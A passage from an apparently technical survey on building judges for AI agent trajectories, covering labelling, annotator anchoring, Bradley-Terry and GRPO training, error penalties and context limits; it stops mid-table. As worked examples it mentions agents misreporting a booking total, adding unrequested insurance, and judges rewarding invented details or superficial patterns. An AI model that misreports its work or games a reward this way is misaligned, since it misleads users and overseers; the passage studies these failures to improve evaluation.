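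Cleaning the data can also leave gaps in it. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no agent had solved, because such tasks often have faulty tests or vague descriptions. ToolPref-Pairwise-30K excludes histories without a perfect response for much the same reason. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes failures on the hardest tasks, where judges of code fixes proved most lenient. It may be worth having a person check some of the unsolved tasks and keeping the failures on those that are sound.

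### What the pairs cost

Wang and colleagues give a formula for the number of judge calls that their method needs:

calls = S × N × J + S × P × J_post

S is the number of tasks, N is the number of candidate trajectories per task, and J is the number of judges that score each candidate. P is the number of pairs formed per task, and J_post is the number of judges that check each pair.

For 1,000 tasks with 10 candidates each, scoring every candidate with 3 judges takes 30,000 calls. Checking 2 pairs per task once each adds 2,000, for a total of 32,000. This yields at most 2,000 pairs, at 16 calls each. The ten candidates might be seven rollouts, two model edits and one rule-based fault, which is close to the mix in Plan-RewardBench.

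Scoring accounts for nearly all the calls, so additional pairs from the same candidates require few extra calls. Ten pairs per task would take 40,000 calls and give up to 10,000 pairs, at 4 calls each. But those pairs would reuse the same trajectories, so the judge would learn less from them than from 10,000 pairs on new tasks.

The cost of the calls depends on the length of the trajectories. If they were as long as those in the hard multi-turn planning group, about 6,500 tokens with the tool descriptions, the 32,000 calls would use roughly 220 million input tokens. All candidates for a task share the same tool descriptions, so the developer can process that part of the input once and reuse it.

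The formula leaves out the rollouts, the edits and the extra calls to settle disagreements between judges. It also counts pairs before the final check removes any. Shum and colleagues ran more than 400,000 rollouts to get about 100,000 usable trajectories, even though they labelled them by running tests, without a judge. A developer should therefore run a small pilot, measure what share of the pairs survives, and use that share to set the budget.

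## Deciding and recording which trajectory is better

Once the developer has candidate trajectories, a person or an automated system has to label which ones are better. A judge trained on those labels will reproduce whatever rule they follow, even an unintended one, so the developer needs to define "better" before choosing who or what will do the labelling.

### What the label should mean

The outcome and process labels that Rosset and colleagues use can disagree. If an agent finds the right jacket in an online shop, reaches a login page without a password, and reports this honestly, the outcome is a failure but the agent gets full credit for process. The formula for the process score is:

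process score = Σ eᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here eᵢ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion i, mᵢ is the number available, and both sums cover only the criteria that apply. In the window-seat task, the agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the flight search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the price of the seat. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77, just below the pass mark of 0.8. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would not have applied and the agent would have scored 9/9.

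An agent loses points only for what it could control. Rosset and colleagues count choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, making unsupported claims and giving up after one failed attempt as within its control, but not login walls, tests that block bots, sold-out items or closed businesses.

| Situation | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall stops the agent, which reports it | Full credit | Failure |
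| The agent gets past the obstacle by using another source and delivers the right result | Success | Success |
| The agent chooses the wrong date | Loses points | Failure, if the date matters to the goal |
| The agent adds an item nobody requested | Loses points according to the harm | Failure |
| The request lacks a detail and the agent asks for it | Success | Success |
| The agent stops before a purchase that the user had already approved | Failure | Failure |

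An honest stop can be hard to distinguish from a lack of effort. If the shop also sold the jacket through a page that needs no login, the agent gave up too early, and an annotator might have to explore the site to find out.

Whether a trajectory with side effects counts as a success depends on the definition of success. Rosset and colleagues almost always mark the outcome as a failure if the agent made a lasting change that the user didn't request. Lù and colleagues ask their experts about success and side effects separately, so an agent that buys the right product and two irrelevant ones can be marked as successful and still get a side-effect flag. A developer who merged the two sets of labels would teach the judge that the same behaviour is both a success and a failure.

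A badly chosen definition of success can reward misconduct. WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, used to fail agents that stopped at a form for customer details, even if they could only have continued by inventing a name and address. A judge trained on labels from this rule could have learned to prefer agents that invented those details. *Fara-1.5* revises the rule so that stopping in such cases counts as a success.

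### What a single preference hides

Two agents might try to reserve the same table. One follows the user's instructions exactly, reaches a login wall and reports it. The other repeats several failed searches, ignores the site's filters, and eventually books the right table. A developer who wants completed tasks would prefer the second trajectory, while one who wants careful steps would prefer the first. A single preference label records which trajectory was preferred but not why, and a judge trained on labels that mix the two standards will learn neither well.

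Such conflicts may be common. On WebTailBench, the Universal Verifier passed 63.5% of GPT-5's runs on process but 39.9% on outcome, so at least 23.6% of the runs passed on process and failed on outcome. Some of that gap may come from the verifier's tendency to reject successful runs, but the choice of label still changes which trajectories a developer would keep.

Whether to rely on the process score or the outcome label depends on the use. For live websites, *Fara-1.5* accepts a trajectory as correct if its process score is at least 0.8, whatever the outcome label. The pipeline can therefore keep an honest run that ended at a login wall, which makes sense for training a new agent to imitate good behaviour. Picking the best of several attempts for a user calls for the outcome label.

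The same pipeline judges two other qualities separately from correctness. One model rates efficiency from 1 to 5, and a trajectory needs at least a 4 to pass. Another checks whether the agent consulted the user before taking any irreversible action the user hadn't approved, and whether it asked for missing information. A trajectory has to pass all three checks, and the separate results show a developer which ones it failed.

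A preference label is also only relative, so if the developer stores only "A is better than B", a judge cannot learn from it that both trajectories were bad. In the storm-warning pair described earlier, even the preferred agent falsely claimed to have tools that could help.

It is safer to record the components and derive the preference from them. The table does this for two attempts at the Denver flight booking. Agent A is the one that added insurance and misreported the total. Agent B is invented for comparison, and the scores are also invented.

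| Field | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Failure | Failure |
| Process score | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Side effects | Unrequested insurance | None |
| Obstacle outside the agent's control | None | Payment page required a login |
| Evidence the labeller had | Booking confirmation | Screenshot of the payment page |
| Who labelled it, and had they seen a model's verdict? | Two people, no | Two people, no |
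| Preference | | Better: honest, and bought nothing unwanted |

A developer who later wants a judge of outcomes can use this record to treat the pair as a tie without anyone rereading the trajectories.

### Tests and state checks

Programs that check the result take little compute, but they often reject valid ways to complete a task. Lù and colleagues had experts label trajectories and compared those labels with the official checks of five web benchmarks.

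| Benchmark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WorkArena (basic office tasks) | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that involve images) | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| WorkArena++ (harder office tasks) | 83.3% | 38.5% |
| WebArena (copies of real sites) | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| AssistantBench (the open web) | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| All | 83.8% | 55.9% |

The AssistantBench figures come from only eight successes. Across the other benchmarks, the checks work very well on simple office tasks but miss more than 40% of successes on everything else. They are still more precise than any of the language-model judges in the same study. Like the GPT-4o judge, they rank two agents in the wrong order on WebArena, scoring the Qwen agent at 29.5% and the GPT-4o agent at 25.6%.

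These errors affect both the "success" and "failure" labels in a training set. The experts marked 27% of the 1,302 trajectories in AgentRewardBench as successes. In 1,000 trajectories with the same success rate, checks with the overall precision and recall would pass about 180, including 29 failures, and reject 820, including 119 successes. About 16% of the "success" labels and 15% of the "failure" labels would be wrong.

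Pairing a passed trajectory with a rejected one reduces the harm from labelling errors. If the errors were independent, 72% of the pairs would contain a real success and a real failure in the right order, 26% would contain two successes or two failures, and only 2% would rank a real failure above a real success. But errors within a task aren't independent. If a check accepts only the exact name of a national park, it rejects every answer written as a full sentence. The short answer then wins every time, and a judge trained on these pairs could learn to prefer short answers.

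Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Counsel*, taken from DA-Code, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks. The user wanted average purchase amounts by device and gender. The agent calculated them correctly and rounded to two decimal places, but the check failed the run because the reference file had over ten. To avoid such tasks, the researchers ran two strong models on every task and dropped any task where fewer than half of the attempts passed. This removes many faulty checks, but it also removes hard tasks whose checks are sound.

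Another remedy is to use code to find the facts and a language model to interpret them. In its synthetic websites, *Fara-1.5* copies the database before and after each run and lists the rows that changed. A model then decides whether those changes are exactly what the user wanted. When the user only wants information, a model or a database query prepares the correct answer in advance, and the pipeline compares the agent's answer with it. The paper gives no figure for its claim that this method makes fewer labelling errors than the Universal Verifier, but the claim is plausible because a short list of changed rows is much easier to judge than dozens of screenshots. The list doesn't cover what the agent told the user. For the Denver booking, it would show the insurance but not that the agent reported $215 after spending $255.

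### How far people agree

Human labels are the usual standard for checking other labels, but they contain errors too. The 89.3% agreement between experts in AgentRewardBench was measured only on GPT-4o's WebArena runs. If both experts passed about 42% of those runs, chance alone would produce 51% agreement, so kappa would be about 0.78. That is good agreement, but the conditions were favourable because the six annotators research web agents and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough.

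Rosset and colleagues found that 8 of 30 runs that the experts had passed were failures, but this doesn't give an error rate for the experts. The reviewer applied Rosset and colleagues' own definition of success, so some of the eight may reflect a different standard from the experts'. The review also covered only passed runs, so it couldn't find any successes the experts had wrongly failed.

Agreement was lower among the outside annotators for CUAVerifierBench, the dataset released with the Universal Verifier. These annotators labelled runs before and after reading the verifier's verdict.

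| Label | Before the verdict | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 79.6% agreement, kappa 0.57 | 82.5% agreement, kappa 0.53 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8% agreement, kappa 0.45 | 72.8% agreement, kappa 0.40 |

The annotators agreed more often on outcomes the second time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell. They passed fewer runs that time, and two people agree more often by chance when most labels are "failure". The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%. A developer who compares kappas from two datasets should therefore check how often agents succeeded in each.

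People find process harder to label than outcome. The annotators' process scores differed by 0.21 on average, and converting the scores to pass or fail at 0.8 gives a kappa of only 0.36. Two people who give 0.75 and 0.85 nearly agree but get opposite labels. This is a good reason to store the scores and to avoid building pairs from small differences in them.

### Correction or anchoring

These annotators changed about one in six of their outcome judgements after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. If the changes corrected mistakes, showing annotators a model's verdict improves labels and takes little effort. But the annotators may have been deferring to a confidently worded explanation, in which case the labels partly reflect the model's judgement instead of theirs.

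Some changes were plainly corrections. One annotator had passed an agent that listed the services at several parcel drop-off points, because the services sounded normal for that company. On rechecking, the annotator found that no screenshot showed any of them. In another run, the agent had set a filter for weekly house cleaning on one site but recommended a cleaner from a different site, with no evidence that this cleaner came weekly. Anyone can check objections like these against the record. The annotators didn't always accept the verifier's reasoning, though. Their majority label differed from the verifier's on 21% of tasks before they read its reasoning and on 9% afterwards.

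Other facts point towards anchoring. Nearly all the changes moved the annotators' labels towards the verifier's, and the verifier is often wrong when it rejects a run. In the test with in-house labels, the published rates imply that about 26 of the 84 runs it rejected were successes. Annotators who believe its objections could therefore become too strict. Even their first labels weren't fully independent of the verifier, because they had used its rubric, though they hadn't seen its scores.

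Rosset and colleagues had no control condition, so the two effects can't be separated. A developer could add one by sometimes showing annotators a plausible argument for a verdict known to be wrong. If the annotators accept many of these arguments, anchoring is a serious problem. The developer could also show annotators the relevant screenshot and criterion without the verdict. In either case, the developer should keep both the first and second labels, and run the final test of the judge on labels from people who never saw a model's verdict.

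The main drawback of human labels is the time they take. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service trajectory and 30 for a coding one, even though they reviewed only the steps that a model had already flagged. At 20 minutes each, labelling both trajectories in 1,000 pairs would take one person about 670 hours. Having a second person label the same pairs would double the total.

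### Panels of language models

For this reason, Wang and colleagues use language models to label most of Plan-RewardBench. Each trajectory gets the median of three scores from 1 to 5. A case is reviewed further if the highest and lowest scores differ by at least two points, if the judgments conflict on a critical fault such as a false claim about a tool, or if candidates tie. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 3 have the same median as 5, 4 and 1, but only the second set differs enough to trigger a review. Wang and colleagues discard cases that remain unclear.

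This procedure catches a fault that one panel member finds and the others miss. If all three miss it, they agree, so the procedure doesn't trigger a review. A panel therefore works better when its members make different mistakes.

Suppose each judgment chooses the better trajectory 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, and keeping only unanimous verdicts would raise accuracy to 98% but discard 48% of the pairs. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and keeping only unanimous verdicts discards nothing. This panel would look more reliable than an independent one because its members never disagree.

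The judges may make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues list only two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so at least two of every three judgments must come from the same model. GPT-5.1 also comes from the same company as GPT-5, which wrote some of the damaged versions. Even judges of different sizes and from different companies share some weaknesses described earlier, such as accepting an agent's own account of its work.

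The human audit described earlier covered 291 pairs: all 51 refusals and 80 from each of the other three groups. A senior annotator settled the disagreements. The audit's kappas of 0.71 to 0.86 measure how well people agreed with each other, not how often the panel was wrong. Finding the panel's error rate would require comparing its labels with the settled human ones.

### When the verdict is right and the reason is wrong

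Some judges write an explanation before their verdict, and a developer may want to train on the explanations too. *Counsel* tests whether they are sound. Its judges looked for errors at each step of 225 trajectories from customer-service and data-analysis agents. They saw only what had happened up to that step. Annotators, who could see the whole trajectory, then rated each of the judges' 1,131 critiques. On the 15 trajectories that all three annotators rated, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

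| Judge | Critiques | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

According to the abstract, the strongest judge finds the right step about 88% of the time and gives a sound reason about 65% of the time. Every judge scores lower than this in the pooled counts. Qwen3 comes closest, at 87% and 60%, while GPT-OSS with low reasoning reaches only 59% and 35%.

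For each judge, about a quarter of the critiques identified a real error but explained it badly. A vote on scores can't detect this, because the verdicts are correct. A model trained to reproduce the explanations would learn the bad reasoning along with the correct verdicts. The developer can train on the verdicts alone, or have people check a sample of the explanations and drop the unsound ones.

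More reasoning reduced GPT-OSS's false alarms from 41% to 16%, so anyone using a model to produce labels should try a higher reasoning setting before paying for more judgments.

The annotators reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged, so *Counsel* doesn't show how many errors no judge flagged. It can still compare the judges, because they all examined the same runs. Qwen3 was slightly more precise than GPT-OSS with high reasoning but made only 148 fully correct critiques, compared with 250 for GPT-OSS. A developer who chose Qwen3 for its precision would miss many errors that GPT-OSS finds.

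Pisupati and colleagues also used the rated critiques as examples in a judge's prompt. The judge checked each step of a customer-service agent and could ask the agent to try once more. Giving the judge 20 critiques that people had rated as fully correct improved the agent's results by a small but statistically significant amount. Adding poor critiques, or giving the examples directly to the agent, produced no significant gain.

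### Does training on a panel's labels only copy its errors?

If a panel of language models labels the training data, the judge learns to imitate the panel. For example, if the panel consistently prefers trajectories with needless tool calls, the judge will too. If the same panel labels the test data, sharing that preference will raise the judge's measured accuracy. This is the circularity objection, and it is most serious when developers train a judge because general-purpose judges aren't accurate enough.

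A panel's errors matter less if they are random. When the panel favours the wrong trajectory in one pair and the right one in a similar pair, the judge can still learn the pattern that holds in most cases. The errors also matter less if the developer only wants a cheap substitute for an expensive panel and can accept the panel's mistakes. Neither point addresses errors that the panel makes every time.

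Labels from tests and database checks avoid this circularity because they don't depend on a model's opinion of the whole run. However, they cover only some tasks and have the errors described above. A developer can use them where they exist and compare them with the panel's labels on the same trajectories. Trajectories where the two differ are good candidates for human review, since either label could be wrong.

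Human auditors can measure the panel's error rate if they don't see its labels first. If the panel is wrong on 8 of 80 audited pairs, its error rate is probably between about 5% and 19%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in one kind of task. The audit corrects only those 80 pairs, so to improve the rest, the developer has to find what the errors have in common, change the rubric or the input, and label the affected pairs again.

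Developers can also give the panel evidence that the trained judge won't have, such as a description of a fault they inserted or, for a natural run, the final database record or the correct answer. The labels then contain information that the panel could not have worked out from the trajectory alone, so the judge can learn more than the panel's usual opinion. This works only if the judge's input contains some sign of the fault.

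None of these replies has been tested directly in the work described here. Wang and colleagues did not train a judge on their labels, and Pisupati and colleagues used their labels only in prompts. A direct test would be to train one judge on the panel's labels and another on human labels for the same trajectories, then compare both judges on runs labelled by people who had seen neither the panel's scores nor its reasons.

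## Choosing the model and the training objective

Once the trajectories have labels, the developer must decide what the judge will output and how it will learn from the labels. Training starts from an existing language model and adjusts it to reduce a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. The choice of loss determines which labels the developer needs, how much computing the training takes, and whether the judge can score a single trajectory without comparing it to another.

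### A scalar score learned from pairs

To build a scalar reward model, a developer replaces the last layer of a language model, which normally picks the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The judge reads the two trajectories in a pair separately and gives each a score, s. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the preferred trajectory is better:

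P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_preferred − s_other))

loss = −ln P

In the pair of flight bookings described earlier, one agent reports the cancellation period correctly and the other gets it wrong. Suppose the judge scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so P is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the judge had reversed the scores, P would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The size of each adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, so the reversed scores would lead to an adjustment about 4.5 times as large.

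The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Anything the two trajectories share, such as task difficulty, cancels out, and the judge can't reduce its loss by learning which tasks are hard. This suits best-of-N selection, where all the candidates are attempts at one task. But the scores have no fixed zero. A score of 1.2 might mean a success on one task and a failure on another, so a single pass mark may not work for both.

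This method needs only preference pairs. Once trained, the judge is fast because it reads each trajectory once and writes no text, but nobody can see why it preferred one trajectory to another.

### A yes/no classifier

A judge can also learn from single trajectories with outcome labels. The judge in *SWE-RM* receives the whole record of a coding agent's work, followed by the final code change and a question: did the agent resolve the user's request? It answers with one word, YES or NO. The loss is −ln p(correct word), so training raises the probability of the right answer. Shum and colleagues then compute the score from the two probabilities:

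score = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. Gan and colleagues' judge uses the same formula.

A classifier can learn from tasks where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, even though these tasks produce no pairs. But it can also reduce its loss by recognising hard tasks and predicting failure, which the Bradley-Terry loss rules out. Developers who want to use a classifier to select between attempts should therefore test how well it ranks attempts within each task.

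The compute needed for training depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the trajectories. Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, which uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, on 100,000 trajectories. That took around 20 hours on four servers with H100 GPUs. Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on inputs of at most 5,120 tokens. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small add-on, less than 1% of its size. Training took one to three GPU-hours per dataset, including the reinforcement learning described below.

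### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

A one-word judge gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. A developer who wants the judge to reason first can collect reasoning from a stronger model, the teacher, and train the judge to reproduce it. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li and colleagues trained step judges with and without this reasoning. Let x be the judge's input, consisting of the history, the two candidate actions in random order, and the tool descriptions. Let y be the correct choice and r the teacher's reasoning.

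ToolPRM-Base: loss = −ln p(y | x)

ToolPRM-CoT: loss = −ln p(r, y | x) = −ln p(r | x) − ln p(y | x, r)

The teacher was GPT-5-mini and the student was Qwen3-4B. The split in the second formula points to a weakness of this method. With 300 tokens of reasoning and a one-token verdict, 300 of the 301 terms in the loss measure how well the student imitates the teacher's prose. The student can do well on those terms by learning to sound like a careful reviewer.

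In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) used GPT-5.5 as a teacher to help train a judge of whole coding trajectories. The teacher compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem and explained what made the difference. Hu and Chong then rewrote this analysis as a separate review of each attempt, because the trained judge sees one trajectory at a time. Comparing attempts should help the teacher find the decisive mistake. But the teacher may notice a missing change only because the other attempt contains it, and a judge that sees only the failed attempt may learn to assert faults it cannot find.

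The developer can discard reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict. *VeriCUA* keeps only the teacher's records whose verdict matches the result of an executable check. This filter still keeps bad reasoning that happens to end in the right verdict. Such reasoning was common among the critiques that Pisupati and colleagues' annotators rated.

Fine-tuning on written reviews also teaches the judge to answer in a usable form. Before training, 9.6% of the answers from Hu and Chong's model were in the wrong format, and afterwards none were. They needed only 10,390 written reviews, and three passes through them took 15 hours on 128 Huawei Ascend chips. The judge also needs extra computation each time it runs, because it writes a review before every verdict.

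### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning lets the judge find its own reasoning. The developer supplies trajectories and labels, and the judge earns a reward when its verdict is right. Most of the judges discussed here use *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which works as follows:

1. The judge reads one example and writes several answers, say eight, each with its own reasoning and verdict.
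2. A program gives an answer a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program works out each answer's advantage, which shows how it did relative to the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely.

If six of the eight verdicts are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only two are right, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, so a rare correct verdict on a hard example has a large effect. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the example. A judge that is right 95% of the time on an example produces a mix of right and wrong verdicts only 34% of the time, while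 one that is right 70% of the time does so 94% of the time. Most of the computation on easy examples is therefore wasted.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one update. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage. Training maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

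where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good token has become more likely by the fraction ε, making it more likely still brings no further gain.

Li and colleagues trained ToolRM this way on 29,500 pairs of responses, without any reasoning from a teacher. They swapped the order of the responses in half of the examples so that the judge couldn't earn rewards by favouring one position. An answer without a readable choice earned 0. In a test where another model used the judge's critiques to correct its tool calls, training reduced the average length of a critique from 3,211 tokens to 1,111, which saves money each time the judge runs.

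ToolPRM-GRPO uses the same kind of reward for choosing between two next actions. On the two benchmarks that supplied no training data, it did better than the untrained model, while ToolPRM-Base and ToolPRM-CoT did worse. This is some evidence that rewarding verdicts generalises better than imitation, though the results cover only single steps and one small model.

A model can earn this reward by guessing or by following superficial patterns, as *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) points out for judges of images. With two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. The pairs without giveaways described earlier leave fewer such patterns to exploit. A developer should also read a sample of the reasoning during training, since a rising reward doesn't show that the reasoning is sound.

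GRPO needs several answers to the same input, which are difficult to get when the judge inspects a live computer. *VeriCUA* instead runs its judge once on each machine after an agent has finished using it, and compares rewards across a batch of different tasks. The reward also depends on whether the judge inspected the machine at all.

Reinforcement learning makes most sense for a judge that writes out its reasoning. If the whole answer is one word, the expected reward is the probability of the correct word, which ordinary fine-tuning raises directly. This may be why reinforcement learning added little to Gan and colleagues' one-word judge, while accuracy rose from 66% to 78% in Hu and Chong's second stage. A judge could get 66% by passing everything.

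That second stage was very expensive.

| Judge | Training method | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM, 30B | YES or NO | 100,000 | 20 hours on four H100 servers |
| SWE-Critix, 30B, first stage | Teacher's reviews | 10,390, three times | 15 hours on 128 chips |
| SWE-Critix, 30B, second stage | GRPO, eight answers each | About 109,000 | 533 hours on 128 chips |

The GRPO stage used about ten times as many chip-hours per trajectory per pass as the first stage, although the two stages used different chips. Most of the difference probably comes from writing eight reviews of every trajectory. Hu and Chong haven't tested whether the judge needed the teacher's reviews before GRPO. ToolRM worked without a teacher's reviews, but it started from models that could already follow the required format, and it judged much shorter inputs.

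### Which model to start from

A bigger model isn't always worth the extra cost. With the same training, Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge scored almost exactly the same as their 4-billion-parameter one. The kind of model mattered more than its size, since the judge built on a model already trained to reason at length was the weakest of the four before this training and the best afterwards. Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning should therefore be wary of choosing a starting model by its score before that training.

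For a one-word classifier, the base model's score is more useful. Gan and colleagues suggest measuring the model's AUROC on a few hundred labelled trajectories before training it. On the code repairs with hidden tests, where every judge failed, the AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing. On simple web tasks it was already 0.98, which left almost nothing to gain. Training is most promising between these extremes. Gan and colleagues drew this rule from seven datasets after seeing the results, so it is a rough guide.

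### Penalising the two errors differently

An ordinary reward treats both kinds of error alike. Gan and colleagues let the developer make one of them more expensive:

r = 1[correct] − λ × 1[passed a failure] − μ × 1[rejected a success]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict therefore earns 1, passing a failure earns −λ, and rejecting a success earns −μ.

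The penalties imply a pass mark. If the judge thinks a trajectory succeeded with probability p, passing it earns p − λ(1 − p) on average and rejecting it earns (1 − p) − μp. Passing is the better choice when

p > (1 + λ) / (2 + λ + μ)

With λ and μ both at 1, the threshold is 50%. Raising μ to 3 lowers it to 33%, so the judge should reject a trajectory only if it is at least 67% sure that the agent failed.

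Setting μ above λ makes sense when a wrongly rejected success cannot be recovered but somebody will catch a wrongly passed failure. Gan and colleagues have in mind a case like this, where the judge removes obvious failures from a queue and people review the rest. Setting λ above μ suits a judge that filters training data or supplies rewards, because the agent learns to repeat the failures the judge passes.

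They measured how much of the queue the judge could reject automatically while maintaining 95% confidence that at most 10% of the rejected trajectories were successes.

| Training | Pass mark implied | Tool-use dialogues | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 29.7% | 58.5% |
| λ = 1, μ = 3 | 33% | 32.1% | 58.5% |
| λ = 1, μ = 5 | 25% | 29.5% | 58.5% |
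| λ = 5, μ = 1 | 75% | 29.3% | 58.5% |

Gan and colleagues conclude that the direction of the penalty matters on the tool-use dialogues, but the evidence is weak. Only μ = 3 stands out, by 31 of 1,280 trajectories, though μ = 5 should have shown the same effect. Each setting had only one training run, and μ = 1 did slightly better on the validation data.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the differences in the table. All eight answers in a GRPO group concern the same trajectory, so only one kind of error is possible, and every reward is either 1 or the same negative number. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the size of the penalty. If six of eight verdicts are right, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73 whether μ is 1 or 5. For the size of the penalty to matter, the developer has to leave out that division or compare rewards across different trajectories. Without the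 division, six right verdicts on a success with μ = 3 give advantages of 1 and −3, and six right verdicts on a failure with λ = 1 give 0.5 and −1.5. Gan and colleagues don't mention making either change, so the differences may be chance.

A developer who only wants a stricter or more lenient judge can simply move the threshold after training. Unequal penalties are worth trying only if they improve the ranking, for instance by giving fewer successful trajectories the lowest scores.

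### Comparing two trajectories or scoring one

ToolRM and the ToolPRM judges compare two candidates, while SWE-RM and SWE-Critix judge one at a time. A scalar model trained on pairs combines both approaches, because it learns from comparisons but scores each trajectory alone.

Comparing two trajectories doubles the judge's input. Two trajectories of 30,000 tokens each need a context window of more than 60,000, and the judge has to keep track of which agent did what. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains reward models for generated images, notes that scoring G candidates takes G evaluations, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. For eight attempts, that is 8 evaluations or 28 comparisons. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, it makes 56 comparisons and reads 112 trajectories, while a judge that scores attempts one at a time reads 8. A knockout tournament needs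 only 7 comparisons, but one mistake can eliminate the best attempt.

A comparison only ranks attempts against each other, so a developer needs individual scores to estimate a success rate, set a threshold for training data, or reward a single attempt. Many reinforcement learning programs also take one score per attempt as input. For these reasons, *Think Before You Score* uses comparisons to train the reward model and individual scores to train the image generator.

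It is unsettled whether a judge learns more from pairs of responses or from single scores. Li and colleagues first tried to train ToolRM to predict the rule-based score of a single response. It learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data and did poorly on new kinds of task, so they switched to pairs. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion after comparing two reward models built from the same base, one trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and the other on people's numerical ratings. The image generator trained with the ratings model produced better-looking images with fewer defects.

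The quality of the labels may explain the difference. The image ratings came from people, while ToolRM's scores came from a program that counts matching arguments, and a model can learn the patterns in such a program's scores without understanding the task. Neither experiment used whole trajectories, so a developer with both kinds of label should train a small judge on each and compare the two judges.

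Judges that reason before scoring tend to give extreme scores. *RRC* (2026) trained one on ratings of chat answers and found that its final probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Once the judge has written "the agent booked the wrong flight", its verdict is almost certain, so the probability no longer separates a slight fault from a serious one. Two good trajectories may also get nearly the same score. *RRC* instead has the judge compare answers and builds rewards from the ranking.

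The judge can also state a probability at the end of its reasoning. In Gan and colleagues' tests on web trajectories, Claude Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.905 when it reasoned and then gave a percentage. Its AUROC was 0.686 when it gave ten one-word verdicts without reasoning and was scored by the share of "success" verdicts. A trained judge could use the same format, though the developer would have to check that it uses the whole range of probabilities.

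### Trajectories that don't fit

A model's context window is the largest input it can read at once. A judge can't score a longer trajectory unless someone shortens it. Shum and colleagues measured the effect of this limit on best-of-32 selection for their stronger agent, which fixes 67.0% of bugs at its first attempt.

| Context window (tokens) | Trajectories scored | Bugs fixed with best of 32 |
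|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

With a window of 32,000 tokens, which was common for earlier judges of coding agents, selection was hardly better than taking the first attempt. The judge could score only one trajectory in eight, so it could not select most of the correct fixes. Coverage doesn't explain all of the gain from longer windows, though. The last increase in window size let the judge score only about 80 more of the 16,000 trajectories, yet it led to seven more fixed bugs. Some of that gain may be chance.

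The extra length is practical for a judge that outputs one word. Shum and colleagues estimate that a 256,000-token window needs about twice the GPU memory of a 32,000-token one, and that two A100 GPUs are enough to run the judge. Training is harder to fit in memory, which is one reason to drop long examples. Hu and Chong removed every trajectory that was above 64,000 tokens or had no submitted fix, which together made up 16% of their data. Their results therefore don't show how the judge would do on the longest runs, which are often the hardest.

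A large context window doesn't guarantee that the judge will use what is in it. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on answers to questions about long documents. They first stretched one judge's window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, either by adjusting how the model represents positions or by fine-tuning it on long texts. Each method helped somewhat on long inputs but made the judge clearly worse on short ones.

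One method trains the judge in two stages. The first stage picks out the passages that matter and has a strong model judge the answers from those alone, because even strong models make mistakes on very long inputs. It then puts the discarded passages back and trains the judge to give the same verdict on the full text, mixing in ordinary short examples so that the judge keeps its existing skills. The second stage trains the judge to prefer verdicts that agree with their own explanations over ones that don't. For a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the process takes at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

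The table shows how often judges chose the better of two answers at each length, and their average on RewardBench, a test with short inputs. Guessing gets 50%.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Short inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
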